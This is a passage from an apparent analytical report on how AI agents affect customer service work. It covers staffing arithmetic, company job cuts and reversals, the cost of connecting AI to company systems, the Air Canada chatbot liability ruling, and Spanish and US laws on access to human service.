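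A company could assign some representatives only to supervise the software. They might notice trouble sooner, but they would spend all day with customers the software had already annoyed, and they could lose touch with ordinary problems. Combining supervision with other chats avoids this and seems to have helped those chats on Taobao, but it leaves less time to watch the software. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither arrangement is best in every respect.

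### Harder contacts for the people who remain

AI agents change the mix of work as well as the amount. On Taobao, 73% of the chats that the AI agent finished alone were about payments. Only 3% were about problems after a sale, such as returns and exchanges, although these made up 47% of all chats. Human agents kept nearly all of the after-sales work and lost some of the simpler payment questions. They also received customers the AI agent had failed to help.

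Suppose the phone company's representatives receive 100 contacts. Sixty are simple and take four minutes each, and 40 are difficult and take 12 minutes each, for a total of 720 minutes of work. Then an AI agent attempts the 60 simple ones. It resolves 50 and passes on the other ten, which take five minutes each because the representative has to read what has already happened. The representatives now handle half as many contacts but still have 530 minutes of work, only 26% less than before. Their average contact takes 10.6 minutes, up from 7.2.

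If the manager cuts half of the staff because the AI agent resolves half of the contacts, the remaining representatives can do only 360 of the 530 minutes of work. Queues will grow, and supervisors may have to answer calls, even if the AI agent works as promised. This mistake is easy to make because software sellers and managers commonly count resolved contacts, while staffing depends on hours of work.

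Customer service beginners normally practise on simple contacts, and AI will leave fewer of those. *Generative AI at Work* suggests that an assistant could help beginners with the harder ones. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment in which a company gave some of its 40 salespeople help from a chatbot. The less skilled among them reported stress and lower morale, while the more skilled felt more motivated and satisfied. Whether AI helps beginners seems to depend on which tasks it leaves them.

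Companies may also need expert representatives to keep the AI up to date, because their chats provide examples of good answers to new problems. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that even the best representatives increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If experts contribute fewer answers of their own, later versions of the software will have fewer good examples to learn from.

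### What has changed since 2024

Alibaba gave the AI agent to all of its customer service workers on 1 September 2024, the day after the trial ended. It apparently found the speed worth the lower ratings, or expected the ratings to improve. Models have become much better since then, and the best now succeed almost every time on some simulated requests. With a current model, technical takeovers, which accounted for 44% of the AI agent's chats in the trial, should be much rarer, and a larger share of requests should be eligible.

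Better AI agents don't necessarily make supervision easier. *Generative AI in Action* cites research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who found that people often put in less effort as their AI tools improve, a pattern he calls "falling asleep at the wheel". A representative will probably stop watching if failures fall from one chat in three to one in a hundred. The monitoring software would then have to catch almost every failure itself, including mistakes the customer doesn't notice. Current models may be better at catching failures than Alibaba's 2024 system was.

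*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from May to September 2026, of Javo, an AI agent that tries to persuade website visitors to buy. On 20 websites with staffed chat, 11.26% of visitors who talked to Javo bought something or took a similar step, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to a person. A conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person. The chat window identified Javo as an AI.

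This is a large change from a 2019 field experiment that Tannenbaum cites, in which telling people beforehand that they would talk to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because the older one involved loan renewals. Customers may have become more used to AI, or the AI may be more useful.

The result doesn't carry over easily to customer service. Tannenbaum's company sells Javo, and the comparison includes only visitors who started a conversation. The trial assigned visitors to an AI or a person at random, but those who chose to talk to the AI may differ from those who chose to talk to the person. Sales conversations also seldom require correcting a bill or calming a customer whom the company has let down. The trial makes it more plausible that customers will now accept AI for simple questions. For harder requests, a repeat of Alibaba's 2024 trial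 with a current model would be much better evidence.

### Cuts that companies reversed

Company announcements about AI's effect on staff usually lack the detail of a field trial. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI system was doing the work of 700 full-time representatives. In 2025 it began hiring people for customer service again. Neither announcement is good evidence of whether AI can replace representatives in general, though many commentators have treated them as proof of opposite answers.

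Klarna's figure described an amount of work, although later accounts often treat it as a count of people who lost their jobs. Chum (2026), for example, is headlined *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers"). The figure could also be too high if Klarna based it on the number of conversations and the AI system took the easier ones. In the phone company example, the AI agent resolves 50% of contacts but saves only 26% of the work. At the same ratio, taking over conversations that would normally occupy 700 people would save the work of about 370.

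Chum's August 2026 article reports that Klarna found it needed experts for complicated cases. This fits the pattern in Alibaba's trial, and it could be true even if the AI system handled simple cases well. Klarna could hire specialists and still employ far fewer people than it would without AI.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal of its AI-related job cuts is better documented. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. These were half of the 90 job cuts it announced at the time, according to Campbell (2025), *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports.

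Staff gave a different account in the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. They said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the 45 cuts and said in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* that it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary. It let the affected workers keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

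The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week would hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. If an average call took ten minutes, those calls would have taken about 333 hours. A full-time representative might spend 30 hours a week on calls, so the bot would have saved the work of about 11 people. For the bot to save the work of 45, the average call would have had to take about 40 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for cutting that many jobs, but it admitted that it hadn't properly considered the needs of the business.

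The two accounts of the calls can also both be true, since the bot might have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total grew by more than that. The bot would then have reduced the representatives' workload, but the bank would still have needed them. The case is therefore clearer evidence that the bank misjudged its staffing needs than that the software failed.

The bank is still expanding its use of AI and cutting jobs. In July 2026, iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* reported that the bank was extending an AI agent that connects customers to the right kind of support. By September it had cut more than 1,000 jobs that year, according to the union's count in Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). Many of these were in technology. The bank said that more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles within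 the company. The 2025 reversal protected one group of representatives, but it is weak evidence of how many the bank will employ in a few years.

### Salesforce's lasting cuts

Salesforce is the main counterexample. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had helped the company reduce its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. That is a cut of about 44%, compared with an average of 16.7% among the companies in Gartner's 2026 survey that had cut staff because of AI. Salesforce was unusually well placed to do this because it sells the AI agents, runs its own support and knows its own software.

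It also has a commercial reason to tell the story, because any client who believes the story might become a buyer. The reduction in headcount doesn't show how much of the work AI took over. Some people may have moved to other teams, and some contacts may have gone to outside providers or disappeared as the products improved. If the AI agents took mainly easy contacts, which take less work, they would have had to resolve considerably more than 44% of all contacts to save 44% of the work.

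Salesforce's later decisions suggest that the cuts have lasted. In June 2026 it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, formerly Intercom, whose AI agent answers customers by chat, email and phone. Salesforce (2026) describes the software as able to resolve complex requests from start to finish. Salesforce has a reason to praise a company it is buying, but the price shows that it expects many more companies to use AI agents for support.

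Salesforce has also continued to lay people off. *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026) reports that a June round affected teams that work on Agentforce, the company's AI agent product. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August cuts fell mainly on engineers, including some in technical support. The official notices don't mention AI, although Benioff continues to credit it with making the company more efficient. The further layoffs make it unlikely that the support team has quietly returned to 9,000, though they don't prove that it is still at 5,000.

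### How to count a reversal

Gartner forecast that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, but this had not happened by the summer of 2026. Well-known cases are a poor guide to how common reversals are, because reporters are drawn to companies that dismiss people and then apologise, and a company that lets its staff shrink through attrition may never announce anything.

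A company can also rehire without reversing its cuts. If a centre cuts its staff from 1,000 to 800 and has a turnover of 30% a year, it must hire 240 people a year to stay at 800. A survey could count this as rehiring within months, even though 200 jobs have gone for good. The same survey might not count the Commonwealth Bank, because the 45 representatives could stay in their jobs rather than being rehired. A better test would be the number of hours people work per contact a year or two after the cuts. At Klarna, that number could be far below its 2023 level if the company has hired a few hundred specialists while its AI system still resolves most conversations.

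## The cost of connecting AI to a company's systems and routines

An AI agent that settles a roaming dispute in a test can't refund anyone until the phone company has connected it to the billing system and decided how much it may refund. Much of this work costs about the same whether the agent handles a thousand contacts or a million, and a better model removes only part of the work. The work can take years at a large, old company, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations change slowly. AI can now do some of it, mainly the programming.

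### What one refund requires

To cancel a wrong $40 charge without a representative's help, the phone company's AI agent would have to read the bill, the terms of the plan and the network logs, and then change the bill. Programs normally exchange such data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. But many contact centres use systems that are decades old and have no API, so staff can change a record only by clicking through screens. Ping Wu, the chief executive of Cresta, describes this problem in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Will Create Abundance and Transform Customer Experience*. He says representatives at the largest American companies use eight to ten systems on average, partly because their employers have bought other companies. Cresta sells AI for contact centres, so it gains if clients think connecting AI to their systems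 is too hard to do alone. But L'Oréal's advisers had much the same problem before they got their assistant.

The AI agent also has to verify who is asking. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the US Treasury's tax inspectorate (TIGTA), found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) repeatedly launched a service first and added identity checks later. The IRS opened a live chat with its staff in November 2017, but for 19 months they couldn't verify who was writing and could answer only general questions. In January 2022 it launched a voice bot that answered common questions, followed five months later by a version that checks identity and can set up a payment plan. The IRS also plans to let its chatbots read and update taxpayers' records, using an outside identity service, but it had set no date for this when it replied to a recommendation published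 by ImproveIRS.

Next, someone has to write down the rules that experienced staff apply from habit. The phone company may never have decided whether a customer who lives near the border deserves a refund every month. The AI also has to use the company's vocabulary. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 representatives at a Chinese power company whose AI assistant transcribed calls and filled in forms. The assistant wrote long descriptions where the company expected its own standard terms, so representatives had to rewrite them. It also used the customer's address to choose the local supply unit, and a wrong choice could send the job to the wrong place. One representative said that editing a draft could take longer than typing the text from scratch.

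The representatives still liked parts of the assistant. They relied on its transcripts to remember addresses, and one continued a call by reading the transcript after his headset failed. But Qin and colleagues found that representatives also had to learn the assistant's quirks, correct its output to meet company rules, and cope with the distraction under pressure. These new burdens probably never appear in a deployment project's budget. Interviews at one site can't show whether the assistant saved time overall.

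The phone company then has to set limits on what the AI agent may do, and the billing system has to enforce them, because a model may fail to follow a written instruction. The system might block any credit above $40, or a second credit within a year. Companies that use AI agents, in customer service and elsewhere, tend to limit how much the agents do without a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems and found that 68% of the AI agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

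Testing usually starts with old disputes and simulated customers, then moves to a small share of real ones. This takes a lot of labour, since 74% of the systems in the same survey relied mainly on people to evaluate them. Checks have to continue after launch. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a review of 1,508 conversations with a new customer service AI agent and 1,508 with the software it was meant to improve on. The AI agent was accurate in 89.5% and the older software in 79.0%, although the company hadn't assigned customers at random. At five minutes per conversation, such a review would take about 250 hours.

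Finally, the AI agent needs a way to hand a customer over to a person. At the IRS, taxpayers who hadn't chosen the right options in the chatbot couldn't prove their identity once they reached an employee, and some had to phone instead. The agency began testing a fix in March 2025, more than three years after it launched the chatbot.

These tasks create permanent jobs. Fin, which Salesforce agreed to buy, advises clients to put named people in charge of the AI agent's knowledge, configuration and results, and to find an executive who can remove obstacles (Fin's *AI Customer Service Implementation Guide (2026)*). Fin's co-founder Des Traynor says in Complex Systems' *Your support rep is also trapped in this call* that some clients now pay such specialists close to an engineer's salary, though the support teams are still smaller overall.

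### Two government projects

The British government spent two and a half years developing and testing its AI chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, before adding it to its mobile app in May 2026, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). The trials included two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). During the project, the team also switched from the technology behind ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude.

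GOV.UK Chat only answers questions from published guidance. It doesn't need access to anyone's account or pay out money, so the project skipped the hardest steps in the refund example. The government hopes that the chatbot will later perform actions too, according to Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*. However, a private company starting today could probably move much faster, because a government has to be unusually careful about wrong answers on tax and benefits, and the models available when the project began in 2023 were much weaker than today's.

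The IRS spent about $7.2 million from one funding programme on its chatbot and live chat in the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. This figure is a poor guide to the price of an AI agent because it doesn't separate the cost of building the services from the cost of running them, and because the chatbot gives preprogrammed answers.

The project is better evidence of how hard monitoring can be. TIGTA found reports showing one employee handling 603 chats at once, although the software allows only three. For 2023 and 2024, the reports contained 635,684 chat outcomes but only 613,056 live chats. In July 2025, the IRS asked its supplier to find the cause of one calculation error, and they were still looking in December. Officials had credited chatbots with reducing phone calls, but TIGTA found that they couldn't substantiate this. A company with records like these couldn't tell whether an AI agent had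 saved any work. It might also draw the wrong conclusion from its staffing. The number of IRS employees answering chats fell from 159 to 127 by July 2025, but this happened during government-wide job cuts.

### The obstacles that companies name

Surveys find different obstacles depending on who is asked. Ayeng reports that executives in the Philippine contact centre association's 2026 survey named staff readiness as the main constraint on expanding AI, followed by cost, data quality, change management and client demand. Roland Berger's *AI in customer service from hype to measurable value* lists old systems, complex integration and poor data as the most common barriers. This difference would make sense if Roland Berger mostly surveyed companies that own their systems. A Philippine provider supplies the staff, but its client usually owns the billing system. The provider may not see the integration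 problem until the client approves a project, and the contract then determines who pays for the work.

Developers surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* instead said their main difficulty was getting AI agents to behave correctly every time, which is closer to Patel's explanation. This overlaps with the executives' answers, because an unreliable agent needs more people to test and supervise it, and an executive might count those people under staff or cost. Surveys like these therefore can't show whether the models or the organisations are holding companies back.

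Experiments also suggest that AI helps less in ordinary workplaces than in controlled trials. In their review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found productivity gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, 15% to 30% in field experiments, and generally less when researchers studied companies' own introductions of AI. They see this as a sign of difficulties with implementation and integration, although the tasks also differed.

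Companies are paying for AI partly by spending less on other things. Customer service leaders' spending on AI rose by 38% while their total budgets rose by only 2%, according to a survey of 199 leaders by Gartner (2026). If AI previously made up 5% of a budget, the increase would use almost all of the budget's growth. If it made up 10%, spending on everything else would have to fall by 2%. Gartner says that leaders are moving money from labour and overheads to technology, so some may be leaving vacancies unfilled to pay for AI before it has taken over any work. In the employment figures, these job losses would look like AI replacing workers, even though fewer staff would be handling the same number of contacts.

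### Why gains in productivity come late

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, explain why official figures can miss the benefits of this kind of spending for years. Their J-curve is mainly about measurement, rather than the dip in performance that people often use the term for. Economists calculate productivity growth as the growth in output that capital and labour don't account for:

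g_A = g_Y − s_K g_K − s_N g_N

Here g_Y, g_K and g_N are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, s_K and s_N are the shares of output paid to capital and labour, and g_A is productivity growth. The hours that staff spend writing refund rules count as labour, but the rules don't count as output. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while a company is preparing to use AI. Later, the rules help produce output but don't count as capital, so measured productivity growth is too high. The error disappears in the long run, once companies invest at a steady rate.

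Suppose the phone company's provider has 100 people who resolve a million contacts a year, or 10,000 each. In the first year of an AI project, it hires ten more people to write rules and test the AI agent, and contacts per worker fall by 9%, to 9,091. In the second year, the AI agent lets 80 people handle the same million contacts, and contacts per worker rise to 12,500. The official figures would show productivity falling and then rising sharply, even though the first year's work made the second year's gain possible. Employment would also rise before it fell, so researchers who surveyed the provider in the first year might count it as evidence that AI creates jobs.

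Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the missing investment. When investors value a company at more than the cost of its buildings and equipment, the difference may reflect processes and training that don't appear in its accounts. This method puts US productivity 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software had a particularly strong effect, while AI's was still small. But a high share price can also reflect market power or misplaced optimism, so these estimates are quite uncertain.

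Companies can also use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result. Until the gains arrive, a company that is wasting money on AI looks much like one that is building something useful. Some early evidence suggests that the gains do arrive. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data in which industrial companies that adopted AI early suffered disruption at first, but most later improved. Contact centres have no production lines to rebuild, so their dip could be shorter.

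### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

AT&T's replacement of its telephone operators tests the idea over a much longer period. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and by the 1920s they made up over half of the workforce at AT&T, then the largest US employer. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why machines took so long to replace them. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it converted its last exchange in 1978.

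The machines themselves caused part of the delay in the first 30 years. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings, and the equipment took about another decade to match operators' speed and accuracy. Patel's explanation fits this period better than the J-curve does.

AT&T also had to change almost everything operators had a part in. Operators timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had made a mistake. Automatic switching required new telephones, directories and accounting, and customers had to learn to dial. In large cities, people used to ask for an exchange by name and then give a four-digit number. They couldn't enter the name on a dial with only numbers, so AT&T put letters next to the digits.

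Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company in this position may automate nothing for a long time. Each activity in the model, such as billing, combines its own task with a central one, such as connecting calls. Automating either task reduces the activity's cost by α/2, and the activity costs β less if both tasks use the same technology. The cost of one activity is then:

- 1 − β if people do both tasks
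- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the central task
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, automating only the central task raises the activity's cost from 0.80 to 0.85, while automating both tasks lowers it to 0.50. To get that saving, the company would have to pay the fixed cost of automating every task, which may be more than it can recover. The Chinese power company had a similar mismatch on a small scale, because its assistant wrote ordinary prose for a system that required standard terms.

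By 1919 AT&T was developing a procedure for reorganisation that it could repeat from city to city, so most of the next 59 years of delay came from small towns having much less to gain from automation. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so the work of connecting calls by hand grew roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. By 1940 AT&T had at least partly automated 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, but only 7% of those outside the largest 500. The last exchange to be automated served an island with about 2,000 people.

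Contact centres may follow a different order. Twice as many contacts bring roughly twice the saving, not four times, so small clients are at less of a disadvantage. Small clients may even automate first if they use standard software that an AI supplier already knows how to connect to. Wu expects that a new online shop selling electric bikes could automate all of its customer service, while a large international company would need much longer. Low wages would also delay a project. If connecting the AI agent costs $500,000 and each contact it resolves saves $2, the client recovers its money after 250,000 contacts, but it needs 500,000 if cheap offshore representatives reduce the saving to $1.

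When a city switched to dial, the number of operators quickly fell by nearly half. Total telephone employment fell less, by about 30%, because companies hired more clerks and mechanics. Yet the number of operators nationwide rose from about 140,000 in 1920 to nearly 190,000 in 1930, while dial service spread to 32% of AT&T's system. Growing demand for calls hid the local losses, and growth may be hiding job losses in the Philippines too.

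AT&T's history is a poor guide to how many years AI will take. AT&T had little competition in most places, and state monopolies ran the telephone service in Britain and Australia, where automation was about as slow. A few independent American companies installed automatic switches well before AT&T did, which suggests a new company without AT&T's routines could move faster. AT&T also had to install new equipment, and sometimes put up a new building, in every place it converted, whereas a contact centre mostly needs new software.

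### Integration work that AI can do itself

AI has become very good at writing software, so it could remove some of the obstacles to its own use. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an engineer used Claude Code to move two parts of an old corporate system to a modern programming language. The study compared what the old and new versions of 12 features did, and recorded the time and cost. Twelve features are a small part of a company's software, but Wu says AI suppliers struggle to connect to systems like this one.

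AI might also make some of the connections unnecessary by learning to use the same screens as representatives. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that records what representatives do on their screens, suggests actions, and tracks whether representatives accept or correct its suggestions. It then does some of the work in the background. In a trial with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system cut representatives' active time by 39% without lowering the quality of support. This is good evidence that a company can automate a large part of the work without first writing out every step, and it weakens Patel's claim that AI can't learn a particular workplace's habits. But the company still needed representatives to teach the system.

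Preparing an AI agent to use a company's written knowledge has become easier too. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes software that advises customer service staff. Its developers gave a general-purpose model a manual, a few scripts and a collection of documents, with no special training. On 132 real cases, the software scored 99.2% for giving equivalent guidance, but it supplied enough evidence in only 83.3%. It also took about 90 seconds per case, a long time for a customer to wait on the phone, while the assistant already in use took eight or nine seconds. The method depends on the company already having good documents.

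Finding out what a company needs is harder to automate. Some AI suppliers send engineers to work with each customer, and *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) tests whether AI could replace them. The test recreates a real project to build a tool that turns questions in plain language into database searches. A simulated customer makes a vague request, and the AI agent has to discover the real requirements by asking questions, which the simulated customer answers from notes on what the real customer wanted. But at the phone company, the billing and customer service departments may disagree about who deserves a refund, in which case an agent can't learn the rule by asking questions because the company hasn't settled on one.

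Faster programming shortens a project only to the extent that programming was delaying it. Suppose connecting the AI agent would take ten months: four for programming, and six for agreeing on rules, approving access and testing with customers. If AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.4 months. AI could save more time by drafting the refund rules and searching test conversations for mistakes. But a manager still has to accept the risk of letting software change bills, and representatives have to learn when to take over. The company can't confirm that the AI agent has fixed a roaming charge until the next month's bill arrives.

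## Liability for wrong answers and laws that protect human service

A company is legally responsible for its AI agent's mistakes, but it is already responsible for its human representatives' mistakes, so liability is a reason to use AI carefully and not necessarily to keep people. Laws that guarantee access to a person are a more direct obstacle, and Spain has had a strict one since December 2025. Two US proposals would instead restrict offshore service, which could make AI more attractive. Law probably explains only a small part of the lag so far, because these measures are very recent or not yet in force.

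### A chatbot's mistake about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's real rule, which did not allow applications after the trip.

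Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but still refused the refund. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won a year later (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

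The tribunal found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. A company does this when it owes a customer a duty of care and carelessly makes an untrue or misleading statement, and the customer reasonably relies on that statement and loses money as a result. Without the chatbot's answer, Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so the answer caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Taken literally, this would also have excused the airline from mistakes by its human staff. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for the chatbot because it was part of the airline's website. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, since customers had no reason to trust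 one part of the site more than another.

The airline's last defence was its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether a well-written contract could protect a company.

The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal made two addition errors of $10 each. Its own figures add up to $670.88 in damages.

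In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), Steve Hedley, a legal scholar at University College Cork, called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), considers it a small step from existing law, which already dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. The chatbot may well have been such a tool. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how it worked, but Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This kind of liability is therefore probably as old as the scripted chatbots that contact centres used for years without much legal trouble.

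### When one wrong rule reaches every customer

An award of $812 wouldn't stop an airline from using AI. The principle that a company is liable for its chatbot's wrong answers matters more than the amount, because a chatbot with a wrong rule may repeat it to everyone who asks.

Suppose 10,000 customers a year ask the phone company about a roaming rule, and each wrong answer costs the company $40. If representatives independently get the rule wrong 1% of the time, the company can expect about 100 wrong answers a year, costing $4,000. The cost will be between $3,000 and $5,000 in nearly every year. Now suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of getting the rule wrong for every customer. The average cost is still $4,000 a year, but the company pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $400,000 in the remaining year.

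A company can also correct an AI agent faster than it can retrain hundreds of people. If the phone company discovered the wrong rule within a month, it would lose about $33,000 instead of $400,000, and the average annual cost would be about $333, far less than with representatives. Air Canada took almost three months to acknowledge its chatbot's mistake, even though Moffatt had a screenshot, so a company can't rely on complaints alone to find errors quickly.

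Human workers can also all make the same mistake. A wrong entry in the decision trees that Taobao's workers followed would mislead customers just as a wrong rule in a chatbot does. AI makes such errors more uniform, but large contact centres had already standardised many of their answers.

A chatbot also leaves better evidence than a phone call does. Moffatt phoned an Air Canada representative on the same day and was told each flight would cost about $380. The tribunal had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but for the phone call it relied on Moffatt's account, which Air Canada didn't contradict with evidence of its own. Written records help customers prove what a company promised, and they let the company find everyone who received the same wrong answer. A regulator could also demand that list.

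Without a regulator or a collective lawsuit, however, a company may pay for only a few of its mistakes. Moffatt pursued the refund for 15 months, and many people would not persist that long for a sum like that. A customer has even less reason to go to a tribunal over a $40 roaming charge.

Companies can't avoid liability by using people instead of AI, even if the people work for someone else. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), a proposal by the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), cites a law that treats the acts and failures of anyone working for a phone company as the company's own. The FCC applies this even to contractors who break the company's rules. People also create some risks of their own, and the proposal refers to staff at foreign call centres who looked up customers' information and sold it to criminals.

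AI therefore raises the risk of one very large loss, but it doesn't necessarily raise the average cost of mistakes. A large company can bear an occasional loss more easily than a small one, and either can limit the loss by restricting what the AI agent may promise. The client and provider can also specify in their contract who pays.

Wrong answers can create larger liabilities in banking, insurance and health. An insurer whose AI agent wrongly tells a patient that a policy covers an operation could owe far more than an airline that misquotes a fare. The insurer therefore has a good reason to let the agent explain how to file a claim but leave decisions about coverage to a person. Such liability is more likely to limit an AI agent's authority than to keep it out of the contact centre.

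### Spain's right to reach a person

Spanish consumer law already required companies that serve customers by phone or online to offer direct personal attention. In December 2025, Spain adopted much more detailed rules. BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025), the official text, forbids companies from using answering machines or similar systems as the only way to reach customer service. The law came into force on 28 December and gave companies six months to adapt, according to a business association's circular, CAEB's *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026).

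The law explicitly allows AI, but a phone menu or chatbot has to let the customer ask for a person at any point, starting with the first menu. That person must respond in real time and give some identification at the start. Companies have to answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes on average. A customer who is unhappy with the representative can ask for a supervisor during the same conversation, and the company may not hang up because the wait has become too long.

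The time limit makes the right useful. Without it, a company could offer a person in theory but use a long queue to steer customers back to the chatbot.

The law covers providers of basic services, such as energy, water, transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or more than €43 million on their balance sheet. For phone companies and banks, their own sector's rules take priority, and this law applies to anything those rules don't cover. Financial supervisors, such as the Bank of Spain, continue to enforce the rules for banks and insurers.

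How many jobs such a right protects depends on how many customers use it. Suppose a large online shop in Spain gets 600 contacts an hour and each takes a representative ten minutes, which keeps 100 representatives busy. An AI agent that could resolve 70% of the contacts would leave work for 30. If half of all customers ask for a person immediately, they keep 50 representatives busy. The AI agent attempts the other 300 contacts and passes on 90, which keep another 15 busy, for a total of 65. If only a tenth of customers ask for a person immediately, the total is 37.

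The three-minute limit also requires some spare staff, but a large centre doesn't need many. Contact centres commonly plan staffing with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that customers arrive at random. If 300 customers an hour ask for a person and each conversation takes ten minutes, 50 representatives are busy on average, and 57 must be on duty for 95% of customers to wait less than three minutes. If only 30 customers an hour ask, five representatives are busy on average and nine must be on duty. The shop could therefore still cut its staff by 84% if requests for a person fell by 90%.

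Surveys suggest that many customers would ask for a person. AnswerConnect, an American company that provides human customer service, told the FCC that 83% of the 6,000 adults in its survey preferred speaking to a human over AI, CX Dive reports. AnswerConnect benefits from this result, and a stated preference doesn't show what people would do if an AI agent could fix their bill immediately. But if even half that share of customers in Spain used their right to speak to a person every time, automation there would slow down considerably.

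The Spanish law applies wherever the contact centre is, and whether a company runs its own customer service or pays a provider. Because companies can comply by using representatives in cheaper countries, the law protects human service but not jobs in Spain.

### American limits on offshore service

The American proposals focus on where representatives work. Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. According to *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025), from Gallego's office, a company would have to give the Department of Labor 120 days' notice before moving call centre work abroad. The company would then go on a public list and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. It could get off the list by bringing the work back and employing at least as many people as it had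 abroad.

The bill would also require companies to disclose whether a customer is dealing with AI and, on request, to transfer the customer to an American call centre, according to *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Access to Quality Customer Service* from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The Department of Labor would report on customer service jobs lost to AI. But the notice and the penalties apply only to moves abroad, so a company would lose its federal grants for moving its Ohio call centre jobs to Manila but not for replacing the call centre with an AI agent.

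The bill has made little progress. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day Gallego and Justice introduced it (GovInfo, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, 2025), and a bill tracker lists no later action (wtfvote.us, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. The Communications Workers of America, a union, was still campaigning for it in autumn 2026. Texas, Louisiana and New York have already passed similar laws, according to *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep* (America's Work Force Union Podcast).

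The FCC's proposal, which it adopted for public comment in March 2026, would affect fewer companies but go further. It would limit the share of customer service calls that phone, cable and satellite television companies handle abroad, perhaps to 30%. Representatives abroad would have to be proficient in American English, say at the start of each call that they were outside the United States, and transfer any customer who asked for an American representative. Companies would have to handle passwords, social security numbers and card details at call centres in the United States. The public had until June to comment and reply, and The Straits Times still described the rules as proposals in November.

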